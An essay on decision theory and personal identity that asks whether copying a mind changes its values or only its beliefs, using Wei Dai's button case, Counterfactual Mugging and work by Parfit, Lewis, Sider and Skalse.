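# Does copying a mind change its values, or only what it has learned? The two explanations and the choices they predict

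## A copy that refuses what its original wanted

Mind copying is a hypothetical procedure that turns one agent into two or more, each with all the original's memories. Philosophers and decision theorists find the idea useful because it separates what a person wants from which person they are, two things that go together in ordinary life. Someone about to be copied may want one copy to bear a small harm so that the other escapes a larger one, but the copy who has to bear it will probably refuse. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, disagreed about the reason for the refusal.

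### The button case

The example that started the disagreement comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory. He gave it in a comment on *The I-Less Eye*, a LessWrong post by the user rwallace, published on 28 March 2010. A machine copies you once, and a random process then labels one copy A and the other B. A is given a button. If A pushes it, A is tortured; otherwise, B is tortured for longer.

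The post, by rwallace, discussed a related puzzle in which a person orders 99 copies of themselves and by law only the original keeps the estate. If the machine makes the copies one at a time, and the person has a 50% chance of finding themselves the original at each step, their chance of still being the original at the end is 0.5 to the power of 99, or practically zero. If the machine makes all the copies at once, the chance is 1 in 100. Yet the same hundred people exist at the end either way. From this, rwallace concluded that questions about what "I" will experience have no unique answer once copying is possible. Dai offered the button case as another, possibly more general, argument against relying on such anticipation.

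Dai gave no durations, so the figures below and the calculations that use them are additions to his case. In this version, A faces one hour of torture and B faces three, and each hour counts as a loss of one unit.

| | Loss to A | Loss to B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pushes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A does not push | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Before the copying, the original looks at the last column. Both copies will remember being the original, and it has no reason yet to favour either, so it counts their hours equally and wants A to push, because a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 3. Now suppose that after the labelling A is selfish in the ordinary sense and cares only about its own pain. A looks at the first column, where pushing means a loss of 1 and refusing means no loss, so it refuses. This is a preference reversal, because A now wants to refuse even though it has all of the original's memories,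 including the memory of wanting A to push.

### Belief and value in the button case

An explanation of the reversal has to distinguish what an agent believes from what it values. Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. An agent who learns something revises its credences by conditioning, also known as Bayesian updating. It drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescales its credences in the rest so that they sum to 1. Suppose you have lost your keys, and your credence is 0.5 that they are in your coat, 0.3 in your bag and 0.2 in the car. If you search the coat and find nothing, you rescale the remaining 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 for the bag and 0.4 for the car.

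Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. In the button case, an hour of torture has a utility of −1. Agents rarely know which outcome an act will bring, so decision theorists rank acts by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. Learning can therefore change which act ranks highest without changing any utility. When you switch from wanting to search the coat to wanting to search the bag, you still value having your keys as much as before.

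The original does not have to care about both copies equally to want A to push, because the original does not know who will get the button. One commenter on the thread held that identity follows continuity of substance, so the person who walked in remains the original and the copy is a new mind with false memories. Someone who believes this and cares only about the body that walked in still wants A to push. The labels are random, so the credence that this body will end up as A is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if A pushes and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if A does not.

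All of this assumes that agents know their own utilities, but people often do not. According to the LessWrong post *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, human brains model the world as though there were a thing called "our values" and try to learn about it as they learn about anything else. Learning something new about their values could also make someone drop a plan, but A learns nothing new about how bad an hour of torture is.

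A does learn which copy it is. This is a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. The difference is easy to miss because the two kinds of belief usually occur together. A complete description of the building after the procedure would include two people, one of whom is A and has a button. A copy could believe all of it and still not know which of the two people it is. Learning "I am A" would tell it which one without adding anything to the description. Conditioning on such a fact looks just like conditioning on the empty coat, in that the possibility "I am B" is eliminated and the probability of "I am A" goes to 1. One commenter in the thread disagreed, denying that probability works at all for uncertainty about who one is.

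Values can also be indexical, meaning that they mention "me" or "here", and two copies with the same indexical values can want different outcomes. A and B both hold the value "I want to avoid pain" equally strongly, but it gives A a reason to refuse to push and B a reason to hope that A pushes.

Another commenter made the point with a robot. Engineers build it to maximise the expected value of an internal register, H, which rises and falls with events in the world. Copying the robot also copies the register, so the instruction to maximise "the value of H" becomes ambiguous. It may mean the register of the copy that is now deciding. A robot built that way refuses the button if it is A, and since "the register of this copy" does not pick out anything definite before the copying, its choices before and after will be inconsistent. Or the instruction may mean the sum, or the average, of all the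 copies' registers. With the figures above, pushing then gives −1 as a sum or −0.5 as an average, against −3 or −1.5 for refusing. This robot prefers pushing whether it decides before or after the copying, and whichever copy it turns out to be. The commenter concluded that one can predict what the robot will do without asking whether it anticipates or experiences anything. That seems right for the robot, but its behaviour follows from how the engineers chose to read H, and the example does not settle which reading fits a human being.

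A policy is a plan that fixes in advance what to do for each thing one might learn. B has no button, so the original compares only two policies, "if I learn that I am A, push" and "if I learn that I am A, do not push". The original prefers the first, by 1 against 3, but a selfish A that has learned it is A prefers to act on the second.

### Three moments

Two events separate the original from the A who refuses. The first is the split, when one agent becomes two or more copies, each with all its memories. The second is when a copy learns its label, meaning which copy it is. Dai moves quickly from one to the other, but there could be a delay between them. The copies might wake in identical rooms and wait an hour before anyone tells them who is A. We can therefore ask at three moments what an agent wants A to do: before the split, between the split and the label, and after the label.

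| Moment | Who exists | What they know about themselves | Preferred act for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | One original | There is only one of them | Push (1 against 3) |
| After the split, before the labels | Two copies | Each is A or B, but does not know which | Not yet worked out |
| After the labels | A and B | Each knows its own label | A, if selfish, prefers not to push (0 against 1) |

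As Dai stated it, the button case gives one preference at the top of the table and the opposite one at the bottom. That alone doesn't show whether the split or the label caused the reversal, because A has gone through both by then. To attribute it to either one, we have to say what a copy wants during the wait between them.

### Time consistency, and why Dai thinks A should push

Dai conceded that, given human nature, a copy of you would probably not push the button, whatever arguments anyone gave it. But he thought an ideally rational A would push it, because refusing would violate time consistency.

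An agent is time-consistent if, when the time comes to act, it still prefers the act it earlier judged best for that moment. Someone who plans a picnic but stays home because of rain is still consistent if the plan was always to go only in good weather. The original's policy likewise covered the case in which a copy learns "I am A". The original knew that one of the copies would learn this, knew what that copy would lose by pushing, and wanted it to push anyway. So A cannot defend its refusal by claiming that the original failed to foresee its circumstances.

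This makes the refusal look worse than an ordinary change of plan, but it does not prove that refusing is irrational. In the comment, Dai assumed without argument that rationality requires time consistency, and a selfish A can reject that premise. A can agree that the original would have wanted it to push and still ask why those wishes should bind it, since the original no longer faces the choice and A will feel the pain.

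If one accepts the premise, it also has a consequence for anticipation, meaning the expectation of undergoing an experience oneself. Dai reasoned that if A anticipates anything, it must anticipate torture if it pushes and no torture if it doesn't. That expectation is accurate, and it always counts against pushing. To decide correctly, A must therefore consider torture equally bad whichever copy undergoes it, and its anticipation of the pain should not affect its decision.

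With these figures, A can care less about B than about itself and still push. Three hours of B's pain outweigh one hour of A's own as long as A minds each hour of B's pain more than a third as much as an hour of its own. But Dai said only that B's torture would last longer, not how much longer. If B faced 61 minutes and A faced 60, an A who discounted B's pain by just 2% would refuse to push, while the original would still want it to. Only an A who gives both copies the same weight agrees with the original however small the gap, so Dai's stronger statement holds for the general case.

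A commenter replying to Dai raised another reason A might push. A might see itself as party to a trade in which each copy takes the other's interests into account in return for the same treatment. A could then do what the original wanted even if its values were entirely selfish, which weakens the step from "A should push" to "A must care about both copies equally". But by the time A has to act, B has no button and can give nothing back, so a selfish A would push because of the trade only if it keeps to bargains it no longer gains from.

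Dai adapted a maxim of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, to state his conclusion. Yudkowsky held that beliefs should "pay rent" in anticipated experiences, meaning that a belief should help its holder predict what will happen. Dai suggested that anticipation should also pay rent, by leading to correct decisions, and that it seems to do so only without mind copying. In ordinary life exactly one future person will remember being you, so dreading an hour of pain amounts to wanting that person to be spared it, and dread is a good guide to action. When there are two such people, the dread attaches to only one of them, and it steers A towards the outcome that the original thought worse.

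Yudkowsky was unwilling to give up anticipation. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, the earlier post to which rwallace's subtitle alludes, he doubted that even a really selfish version of himself could jump off a cliff, smug because a different person would hit the ground. He allowed that argument might one day force him into that position, but he did not yet feel forced, and he expected to be no less confused if he denied subjective continuity. This is more a conviction than an argument, but most people share it. It also weakens Dai's position less than it may appear to, because only one person reaches the bottom of the cliff, and anticipation is still useful in such cases. Dai did not deny that A will feel the pain, only that this should decide what A does.

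The question of what A ought to do is separate from the question of why a person who wanted A to push would want the opposite as A. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, held that splitting changes the agent's values (the copying view). Dai replied that the agent's values only appear to change, because the agent conditions on being one particular copy (the updating view).

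## The case that copying changes values

Nesov gave his explanation in a reply to Dai's button case, in the comments on *The I-Less Eye*. He began with the claim that, at an intuitive level, a "huge chunk" of human preference depends on what people expect to experience themselves. For example, you keep your hand off a hot stove because you expect that touching it would hurt, and you book a holiday because you expect to enjoy it.

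An expectation about future experience has to be about a particular person. After copying, two people have equal claims to be the subject of "my future experience", and the phrase does not identify either one. The copies inherit the habit of basing what they want on what they expect to experience. Each copy has a single future, so the habit works as well as before, except that each now dreads only its own pain.

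Nesov concluded that copying people virtually guarantees that their preferences won't be reflectively consistent. An agent's preferences are reflectively consistent if the agent can examine them without wishing to replace them. The original in the button case does wish to replace them, because it can foresee that A will refuse to push and wants A to have different preferences. Nesov therefore holds that thought experiments about copying involve a dramatic change in the agent's values, which the people who devise them treat as minor.

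### Wanting by expecting

Many human preferences, such as those people express in their wills, have nothing to do with what the person will experience. In *Anticipation and Prudential Concern*, Clas Weber quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's remark that he might care more about his child's pain than his own and still be unable to anticipate the child's pain fearfully. Copying creates no conflict over a preference like this, because both copies of a parent want the same child to be well. Nesov can accept all of this, because he said only that a great deal of preference depends on expected experience, and the button case is about one's own pain, where people rely on such expectations most.

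Weber also argues that people can have self-interested reasons to care about experiences they cannot anticipate. He imagines a man, blind from birth, who will wake tomorrow with full vision and then get a flu shot. The man cannot imagine what seeing the needle will be like, but he should still have the same special concern for the person who sees it that he has for himself now. If he can have this concern without anticipating the experience, perhaps the original can also want things for its copies without being able to foresee "its" experience. But the blind man knows whose experience he cannot imagine, since only one person will wake up in his bed. The original does not know whose experience will be its own, so Nesov's argument depends mainly on whether "my future experience" really stops referring to anyone's experience after copying.

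### Who "I" will be after a split

Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of fission, in which one person divides into two. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, took up a case from the philosopher David Wiggins in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have the man's character and seem to remember his life. Parfit considered three accounts of what has happened to the man:

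- He does not survive. But people have survived the destruction of half their brain, so he would presumably survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. Parfit could not see how a second successful transplant could turn this into a failure.
- He survives as one of the two people. But the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one person rather than the other.
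- He survives as both. But the two could live at opposite ends of the earth, and it would be strange to deny that they are different people. If they fought a duel, we would have to ask whether three people were fighting.

Parfit argued that the man's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, so identity is not the important question. Regarding the operation as death would be like thinking that it is death to take a drug that could double your years of life. The only difference is that in fission the extra years run concurrently.

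So Parfit could agree with Nesov that "Which one will be me?" has no answer, but he denied that concern for the future requires one. If he was right, the original still has its usual reasons to dread both A's hour of torture and B's three hours.

Parfit's argument does not refute Nesov, because it concerns what people have reason to care about, and Nesov was describing what they do care about. Parfit also admitted that most people are inclined to disagree with him. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), he granted that someone about to divide may well protest that ceasing to exist cannot be as good as surviving. He also mentioned a reaction Michael Woods had suggested to him, that division brings too much rather than too little. Parfit allowed that division might not be quite as good as ordinary survival, just as being married twice might not be quite as good as being married once, but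 he thought it absurd to claim that being married twice amounts to remaining single.

The philosopher J. David Velleman argued that people who are about to divide cannot anticipate what will happen to them afterwards, a view close to Nesov's. Theodore Sider (2018) describes and criticises his argument in *Asymmetric personal identity*. According to Velleman, when you imagine being Napoleon, you have to stipulate that he is the person you are imagining being, but when you anticipate tomorrow's breakfast, the thought is automatically about you. A person about to divide has two successors and would have to stipulate which one to imagine being, so they would be imagining rather than anticipating. On Velleman's view, such a person cannot even ask, "What will I be doing tomorrow?"

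Sider was not convinced. He thought someone entering the fission chamber for the first time might struggle to anticipate anything, but he asked readers to consider a veteran who has entered it many times. One successor always wakes in a red room and the other in a blue room, and the veteran remembers waking in each about half the time. Sider thought that in her place he would expect to wake in a recovery room, with a 50% chance that it would be red.

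Weber objects to Velleman's assumption that only a stipulation could settle which successor you are thinking of. Suppose the fission device tattoos "Lefty" on one successor's left arm and "Righty" on the other's right arm. You can imagine waking up and finding the Lefty tattoo, and because you know how the device works, your thought is about Lefty. The labels in the button case would also settle which successor the original is thinking of. The original can imagine someone handing it the button, and then imagine waking as the copy without one. Weber accepts that nobody can anticipate both successors' experiences together, since that would mean imagining a divided consciousness, but he thinks we can anticipate them one at a time.

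Unlike Velleman or Sider, a commenter on *The I-Less Eye* expected with 100% certainty to be the original and with 100% certainty to be the copy, because both would remember having expected it. Sider shows that this need not be a contradiction. On the theory of persons he defends, "I will wake in a red room" is true if any of the speaker's successors wakes in a red room, and "I will wake in a blue room" is true if any of them wakes in a blue one, so both can be true. He considers it a problem that the theory seems to demand certainty about both, when 50% is a reasonable answer.

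Intelligent people disagree widely about what they would expect before a split, which supports Nesov. Some answer "nothing", some "one or the other" and some "both". But the last two answers lead to the same choice in the button case. Someone who expects a 50% chance of becoming each copy expects less torture on average if A pushes, and someone who is certain of becoming both expects less in total, so both want A to push. Only someone who expects nothing has no preference based on anticipation.

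### Two people all along

The American philosopher David Lewis tried to restore the single referent. In "Survival and Identity" (1976), he argued that a person is made up of stages, as a road is made up of stretches. Two people can share stages before a fission, just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The original would then be two people all along, each with exactly one future.

Parfit replied that this does not give each person what they want. Suppose one of Lewis's two people dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. On Lewis's account, the person who dies has what matters in survival, because the stage he shared before the division continues into the other person's long life. Parfit objected that the wrong person survives. He also found it odd to count one ordinary person as two only because of what happens later, and compared it to claiming that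 East and West Germany were different nations before 1945.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that before the division neither person can want only his own survival. The two people share a single stage at that time, so any thought it has belongs to both, and it cannot want one thing for one person and something else for the other. If it thinks "Let me survive", "me" fails to pick out one person, just as "the senator from Ohio" fails to pick out one senator when Ohio has two. The two people can instead share a plural desire, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive").

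Lewis thought the weak desire was the more important one. His example was survival insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. Technicians record your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, play the latest recording into a new body. The person who went on living after the recording still dies in the accident. If the insurance would satisfy you even so, your desire to survive is mostly the weak one.

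This supports Nesov, though Lewis was trying to defend common sense. Lewis accepted that the ordinary, singular wish about one's own future cannot be satisfied before a split, even though he believed two people were present to have it. He concluded only that the original's wishes have to take a plural form, not that it wants nothing.

*Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival* (Rebecca Roache, 2010) reviews attempts to improve on Lewis's answer. One is Eugene Mills's proposal that the two people have separate but exactly similar streams of consciousness before the division, so that each means himself when he says "me". Applied to the button case, this proposal is awkward for the view that copying changes values. It implies that the person who will become A and the person who will become B each already want to avoid their own pain. Neither knows which he is, but each already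 has the values he will have afterwards, and copying changes only the fact that they share a body.

Roache rejects this whole family of views because the two people exist only if the division takes place. They could not both have been there and died in an accident before the machine ran, so their survival until the division is guaranteed. Ordinary people have no such guarantee, so she doubts that these two can tell us what ordinary people should want from fission. Her argument is about survival until the division, and A's torture comes afterwards, when A is as vulnerable as anyone. But it is still a good reason not to rest the case against Nesov on Mills's proposal, because if the machine broke down at the last moment, there would have been only one person with one set of wishes.

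### The same goal in two copies

Morendil, the commenter who devised the robot with the internal register H, found a similar gap in an agent with no feelings about its future. When the robot is A, it does not push if "the value of H" means the value in its own register, but it does push if the phrase means the sum or average of all the copies' registers.

A robot that maximises the sum of the registers and one that maximises their average will always act the same way when the number of copies is fixed, as it would be if copying were impossible, but they can differ on whether to make a copy. Suppose a robot's register will reach 10 if it stays single, and each of the two registers will reach 6 if it has itself copied. Copying raises the sum from 10 to 12 but lowers the average from 10 to 6, so the robot that maximises the sum has itself copied and the one that maximises the average stays single.

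Morendil wondered whether "the value of H" had ever been unambiguous. Even without copying, he pointed out, engineers must decide what the instruction means when a choice made now will affect H later by an amount that depends on how high H is then. If the instruction was always ambiguous, copying reveals a gap in it without changing it. Suppose a woman's will leaves her house "to my nephew", and her sister then has a second son. The woman's wishes may not have changed, but the will no longer settles who gets the house.

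Nesov could answer that human beings have no engineers to choose a reading for them, and that after a split they behave like the robot that looks only at its own register. This is probably true, and it explains why A refuses. But that robot runs the same program before and after copying, so its refusal does not show that its goal has changed.

In *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (2018), Joar Skalse makes what looks like a better case that copying changes values. Skalse defines a utility function as a function from possible states of the world to numbers, and says roughly that an agent optimises one if it pushes its surroundings towards states with higher numbers. If two copies of a program with the goal "gain resources" run in the same place, each tries to get the resources for itself, so they push the world towards different states. By Skalse's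 definition, they are optimising different utility functions, although their code is identical.

Robert Miles, commenting on the post, traced this to words like "me" and "I" in the code. "Maximise the resources that I have control over" does not assign a number to any state of the world until we know which agent is running it. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of two clones, Alice and Bob, who each want dollars in their own wallet and end up fighting over them because their goals still refer to different wallets after the cloning. Chris van Merwijk thought that utility functions could differ even if the code never mentions itself. Two identical worms in different places would have different utility functions, he thought, because their atoms are in different locations. philh replied that under Skalse's definitions the worms would be pursuing the same utility function through different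 actions.

Skalse's argument shows that A and B can want different states of the world. To find out whether their values have changed, we can write the value "I want to avoid torture" as a function V(w, x), equal to minus the number of hours of torture that person x suffers in world state w. If A pushes, V is −1 for A and 0 for B. If A does not push, V is 0 for A and −3 for B. V therefore ranks not pushing higher when x is A, and pushing higher when x is B. These two rankings belong to different utility functions in Skalse's sense, but both come from V, which is the same for A and B. The goal in Miles's example works in the same way.

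Skalse's definition is more useful for predicting who will fight whom, since Alice and Bob will fight however similar they are inside. It works less well as a test of whether someone's values have changed. A person who wants to be free of pain right now prefers different states of the world from one minute to the next, because "now" refers to a new minute each time. If that counted as a change of values, everyone's values would be changing all the time, and copying would not be a special case. It is more natural to say that the person has wanted the same thing throughout, and that A has too.

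The commenter cousin_it objected that a very smart agent would rewrite its goal at the start so that its copies agreed. Skalse answered that any agents with different preferences may lose less by cooperating than by fighting, whether or not they share their code.

V determines what A and B should each want, but not what the original should want before it is copied. The original will be followed by two people, and V assigns two numbers to every state of the world, one for A and one for B, without a rule for combining them. So if copying does create a problem about values, the problem lies with the original rather than with A.

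### Does the original have a definite preference?

Nesov said something similar later in the thread, when Dai compared the button case to a coin flip. Nesov then said the main difficulty was that people fail to assign their preference at all, rather than that they assign it to the wrong person. They do not know what the correct preference is or how to find it. He compared this to the question of whether, when more people are at stake, we should care more in total or care the same amount in total and less about each person. The first option corresponds to the robot's sum and the second to its average.

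This makes it harder to say that copying changes values, because a value must already exist before it can change. Someone who has no opinion about opera, then hears an opera and dislikes it, has not changed their mind. Similarly, if the original had no preference about what A should do, A's refusal to push does not reverse a preference.

Nesov's first comment seems to assume the opposite. He said there that acting rationally in these situations would mean getting past the mechanism of anticipated experience to the preference it represents, and that humans can't do this. That implies such a preference exists. If it does, nothing in his argument shows that copying changes it. The inherited mechanism may just represent it badly once there are two people to care about.

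In the button case, however, the original needs only to dislike pain and treat the two copies alike, not to have a complete theory of how to value copies. The table compares four rules for weighing the copies' hours of torture. The last column describes a case modified from Dai's, in which both copies are tortured for two hours if A pushes the button, and B alone is tortured for three hours if A does not.

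| Rule | Button case | Changed case |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | Push (1 against 3) | Don't push (4 against 3) |
| Minimise the average | Push (0.5 against 1.5) | Don't push (2 against 1.5) |
| Minimise the hours of whoever suffers more | Push (1 against 3) | Push (2 against 3) |
| Minimise the hours of whoever suffers less | No preference (0 against 0) | Don't push (2 against 0) |

No rule in the table favours refusing in the button case. Whatever A does, one copy escapes torture completely, and the other suffers less if A pushes. Lewis's plural desires lead to the same result if we extend them from survival to pain. A's choice doesn't affect "let at least one of us escape torture", which is satisfied either way, or "let all of us escape torture", which can't be satisfied. But "let none of us suffer more than two hours" is satisfied only if A pushes.

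So in Dai's own example the original has a definite preference, and A wants the opposite. In the changed case the rules disagree, and Nesov's account of the difficulty seems right. A person could think hard about whether they preferred two hours each or three hours for one, and still not know what they wanted for their copies. If A then refused to push, we could not say that A had gone against the original's wishes, because the original had not settled on any.

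Nesov could still say that the original's preference for pushing in the button case doesn't come from self-interest. A kind stranger would also want A to push, and perhaps the original wants it for the same reason. Weber suggests checking this with a test from the philosopher Peter Unger. He thinks that even a purely selfish person about to divide would accept some pain now to spare one of their successors much greater pain tomorrow. If he is right, a selfish original would accept a few minutes of pain tonight to make sure that A pushes, and concern for its own future still influences its choice before the split. Weber relies on intuition here, not on an experiment, but the value behind the choice seems to be "I want to avoid pain", which is also the value that later makes A refuse.

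Values might also change when a concept they depend on turns out to make no sense. Another commenter on the thread, Roko, asked what should happen to someone in this position. His example was a believer who plans his life around God's will and would lose a great deal by learning that God does not exist. One reply was that such a person should adapt the old preference to something that does make sense. An original who realises that "my future experience" refers to nothing after a split might do the same, and decide to minimise the total pain of all its copies.

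That would be a real change of values, but thinking about copying would cause it, and it could happen even if the machine never ran. If it happened before the machine ran, both copies would inherit the new value. An A who had fully adopted it would push the button. If A refused, it would be acting on the original's older habit of dreading its own pain.

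## The case that updating explains the change

Dai answered Nesov with one of Nesov's own thought experiments, in which a single person wants one thing before a coin toss and the opposite after hearing the result. The experiment involves no copying, so Dai took it as a sign that copying is not what makes A refuse to push the button.

### Counterfactual Mugging

Nesov published the puzzle as *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong in 2009. Omega is a being that never lies and can predict what you would do even in situations that never arise. It tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks you for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Your decision has no other consequences, and you will never meet Omega again.

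Before the toss there are two policies to compare. If you would refuse to pay, no money changes hands on either result, so refusing is worth nothing. The expected value of paying is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = +$4,950.

Anyone who heard about the game in advance would therefore want to be someone who pays. After the coin has landed tails, paying would only lose them $100, so they would rather refuse. This is a preference reversal like the one in the button case, because the earlier judgement was about exactly this event.

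Nesov specified that you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you can't commit in advance to paying. With earlier notice, you could sign a contract that costs you $1,000 if Omega asks and you don't pay, which would make refusing more expensive than paying. Nesov asked his readers whether giving up $100 counts as winning when the benefit is only counterfactual, meaning that it belongs to a course of events that didn't happen.

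One commenter retold the story with a neighbour in Omega's place. A company is selling $100 lottery tickets door to door, with a $10,000 prize. You are out when it reaches your house and only two tickets are left, so your friend Bob buys one for you. The ticket loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Some readers thought you clearly owe him the money. Others pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to look after, and that the story leaves out whether Bob would have kept the prize if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Paying Bob feels natural partly because the retelling restores reasons for paying that Nesov had removed.

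Another commenter imagined Omega telling you instead that it would have given you $10,000, but it had predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. A sceptic replied that the coin has already landed on the losing side, and that paying $100 now can't improve your chance of getting $10,000. Both are right about the point in time they have in mind.

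### One person, no copying machine

Dai saw the parallel after reading Morendil's comment about the robot. He described Omega's coin as splitting you into two copies in different possible worlds. The copy who hears "tails" is in A's position, since it can accept a small loss so that someone with the same past does much better. Dai thought it was rational to make the sacrifice in both cases. Because the mugging produces the reversal without copying a mind, he thought the analogy indicated that Bayesian updating causes the apparent change of values.

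For this argument to work, "splitting" has to be a metaphor. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If Omega tossed a quantum coin, a real person would hear "heads" in another branch, so the toss would be a kind of copying. Nesov excluded this by asking readers, in a postscript, to assume that the coin is deterministic and gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of worlds. You can then ignore the few people who hear "heads".

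Omega might still create a copy of you if it predicts your choice by simulating you. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how suspecting that you are the simulation affects your choices, starting with Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 probability that you are the predictor's simulation, and you consider only what your choice will cause. Taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you are the real person. The expected gain from taking only the opaque box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

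The same reasoning applies to the mugging. If you hear "tails" but might be a simulation, the real coin may have landed heads. With Nesov's sums, paying has the higher expected value once your credence in being simulated exceeds 1 in 101, provided a simulated you would care about the real you's money. So the suspicion that you are a copy removes the reversal by restoring the uncertainty about the coin that Omega's announcement had taken away. This is what we would expect if losing that uncertainty caused the reversal. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a LessWrong post from 2023, notes that this reasoning subtly violates the assumption that Omega is honest, since Omega would be telling the simulated person something false.

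*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a card game that needs neither Omega nor a simulation. Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is in another room and can't see her face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

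Suppose Alice has a Low card. If she shows it, Bob's p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has a High card. Her expected loss is then 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob can only answer 0.5, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. So before the deal Alice wants to hide any Low card she gets, but once she sees one she wants to show it. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging, and playing it requires only a perceptive opponent.

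A reply to Dai in the original thread proposed another case without copying. You wake up with no memory of yesterday, and Omega offers you two boxes. You will be tortured briefly now if you take the first, but not if you take the second. Omega has already predicted your choice. If it expected you to take the first, it drugged you so that you slept through yesterday. If it expected you to take the second, it tortured you for a very long time yesterday and then erased the memory. Most people would feel a strong pull towards the second box, although a few days ago they would have paid to stop themselves from taking it. This too shows that one person can undergo such a reversal. But it helps less in deciding whether updating is responsible, because many people mind pain less once it is over, whatever they have learned.

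These cases show that a preference can reverse without copying, but copying could still cause the reversal in the button case. Dai's analogy makes updating a plausible cause of A's refusal. To find out whether it is the actual cause, we have to look at when A's preference changes.

### The hour of waiting

Neither Dai nor Nesov made the following argument. Suppose the machine has made the copies, and both are waiting in identical rooms to learn their labels. To concede as much as possible to the copying view, suppose also that the split has made each copy completely selfish, so that it cares about its own pain but not the other's.

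A waiting copy has a credence of 0.5 that it is A, so its expected loss is 0.5 if A pushes and 1.5 if A doesn't. These figures are the same as for an original who cares only about the body that walked in. The copy therefore wants A to push, even though it is selfish and the split is over.

Then someone tells it that it is A. Its credence in "I am A" rises to 1, and it now expects to lose 1 by pushing and 0 by refusing, so its preference reverses. Only the change in credence caused this. It still considers an hour of its own pain as bad as before, and it still doesn't care about the other copy's pain.

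The mugging has a similar interval if Omega tosses the coin, covers it, and, before looking, lets you decide whether you will pay on tails. The result is already fixed, but you would still agree to pay. The table gives the gain from pushing or paying at each stage. A minus sign means the person would rather not push or pay.

| | Before the split or toss | After it, before the news | After the news |
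|---|---|---|---|
| Button case, in hours of torture avoided | +2 in total, or +1 per copy | +1 for each selfish copy | −1 for A, +3 for B |
| Counterfactual Mugging | +$4,950 | +$4,950 | −$100 on tails, +$10,000 on heads |

The numbers in the last column average to the number before them. In the button case, the mean of −1 and +3 is +1, and in the mugging, the mean of −$100 and +$10,000 is +$4,950. The waiting copy's wish that A should push is therefore the average of what it will want as A and what it will want as B. When the copy learns its label, it keeps one part of that average and drops the other. B's preference also changes, but in the opposite direction. B wants A to push three times as strongly after learning the label as before, and nobody calls that a change of values.

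If a change in belief explains the change in preference, weaker evidence should have a weaker effect, and it does. A selfish copy wants A to push as long as its credence in being A is below 0.75. Suppose an attendant who reads the labels correctly 70% of the time tells the copy that it is A. The copy expects to lose 0.7 if A pushes and 0.9 if A doesn't, so it wants A to push. If the attendant is right 80% of the time, the copy expects to lose 0.8 if A pushes and 0.6 if A doesn't, so it wants A to refuse. In the mugging, you would agree to pay until you were about 99% sure that the covered coin was tails. A change of values at the moment of the split would not explain why the preference reverses at these levels of confidence.

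How much the argument relies on the figure of 0.5 depends on the durations. With one hour against three, the copy's credence in being A could be well above 0.5 and it would still want A to push. With 60 minutes against 61, that credence would have to stay below about 0.504. The argument would then be much less convincing to someone who doubts that a copy can assign probabilities to being A or B.

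The waiting room shows when A's preference reverses, but it doesn't prove that the split left the copies' values unchanged. The argument began by supposing that the split had made them selfish, and a selfish copy still chooses as the original would have wished until the label arrives. Its choice during the wait therefore can't reveal whether its concern narrowed at the split.

### When conditioning reverses a choice

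People update their beliefs all the time without regretting it. These cases are different because what you do after seeing one piece of evidence affects what you get if you see different evidence. If you pay when the coin lands tails, you are richer when it lands heads. If the copy that learns "I am A" pushes, the copy that learns "I am B" escapes three hours of torture.

Suppose you will receive some evidence with probability p and different evidence with probability 1 − p. Let g be what you gain by a certain act when you receive the first evidence, with losses counted as negative. Let s be the difference that acting this way on the first evidence makes to your payoff when you receive the other evidence. Before you learn anything, planning to do the act is worth

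p × g + (1 − p) × s.

After you receive the first evidence, you condition on it, and the act is worth g. Conditioning has removed s from the calculation.

If s is zero, the plan is worth p × g, which has the same sign as g, so you will later agree with your plan. You will reverse your view only if s has the opposite sign from g and is large enough to outweigh it. If Omega offered $50 on heads instead of $10,000, the plan to pay would be worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $50 = −$25, and you would oppose paying both before and after the toss.

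An ordinary bet has no s. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and offers you a $10 ticket that pays $36 if the die shows a six. Without more information, the ticket is worth $6, so you shouldn't buy it. Before you decide, though, they tell you whether the number is high (four, five or six) or low. If you hear "high", the chance of a six is one in three, the ticket is worth $12, and you gain $2 on average by buying it. You have changed your mind about the ticket but kept to your earlier plan, because "buy if I hear 'high'" was already the best plan before the roll. Buying the ticket after a high roll doesn't affect what happens to you after a low one.

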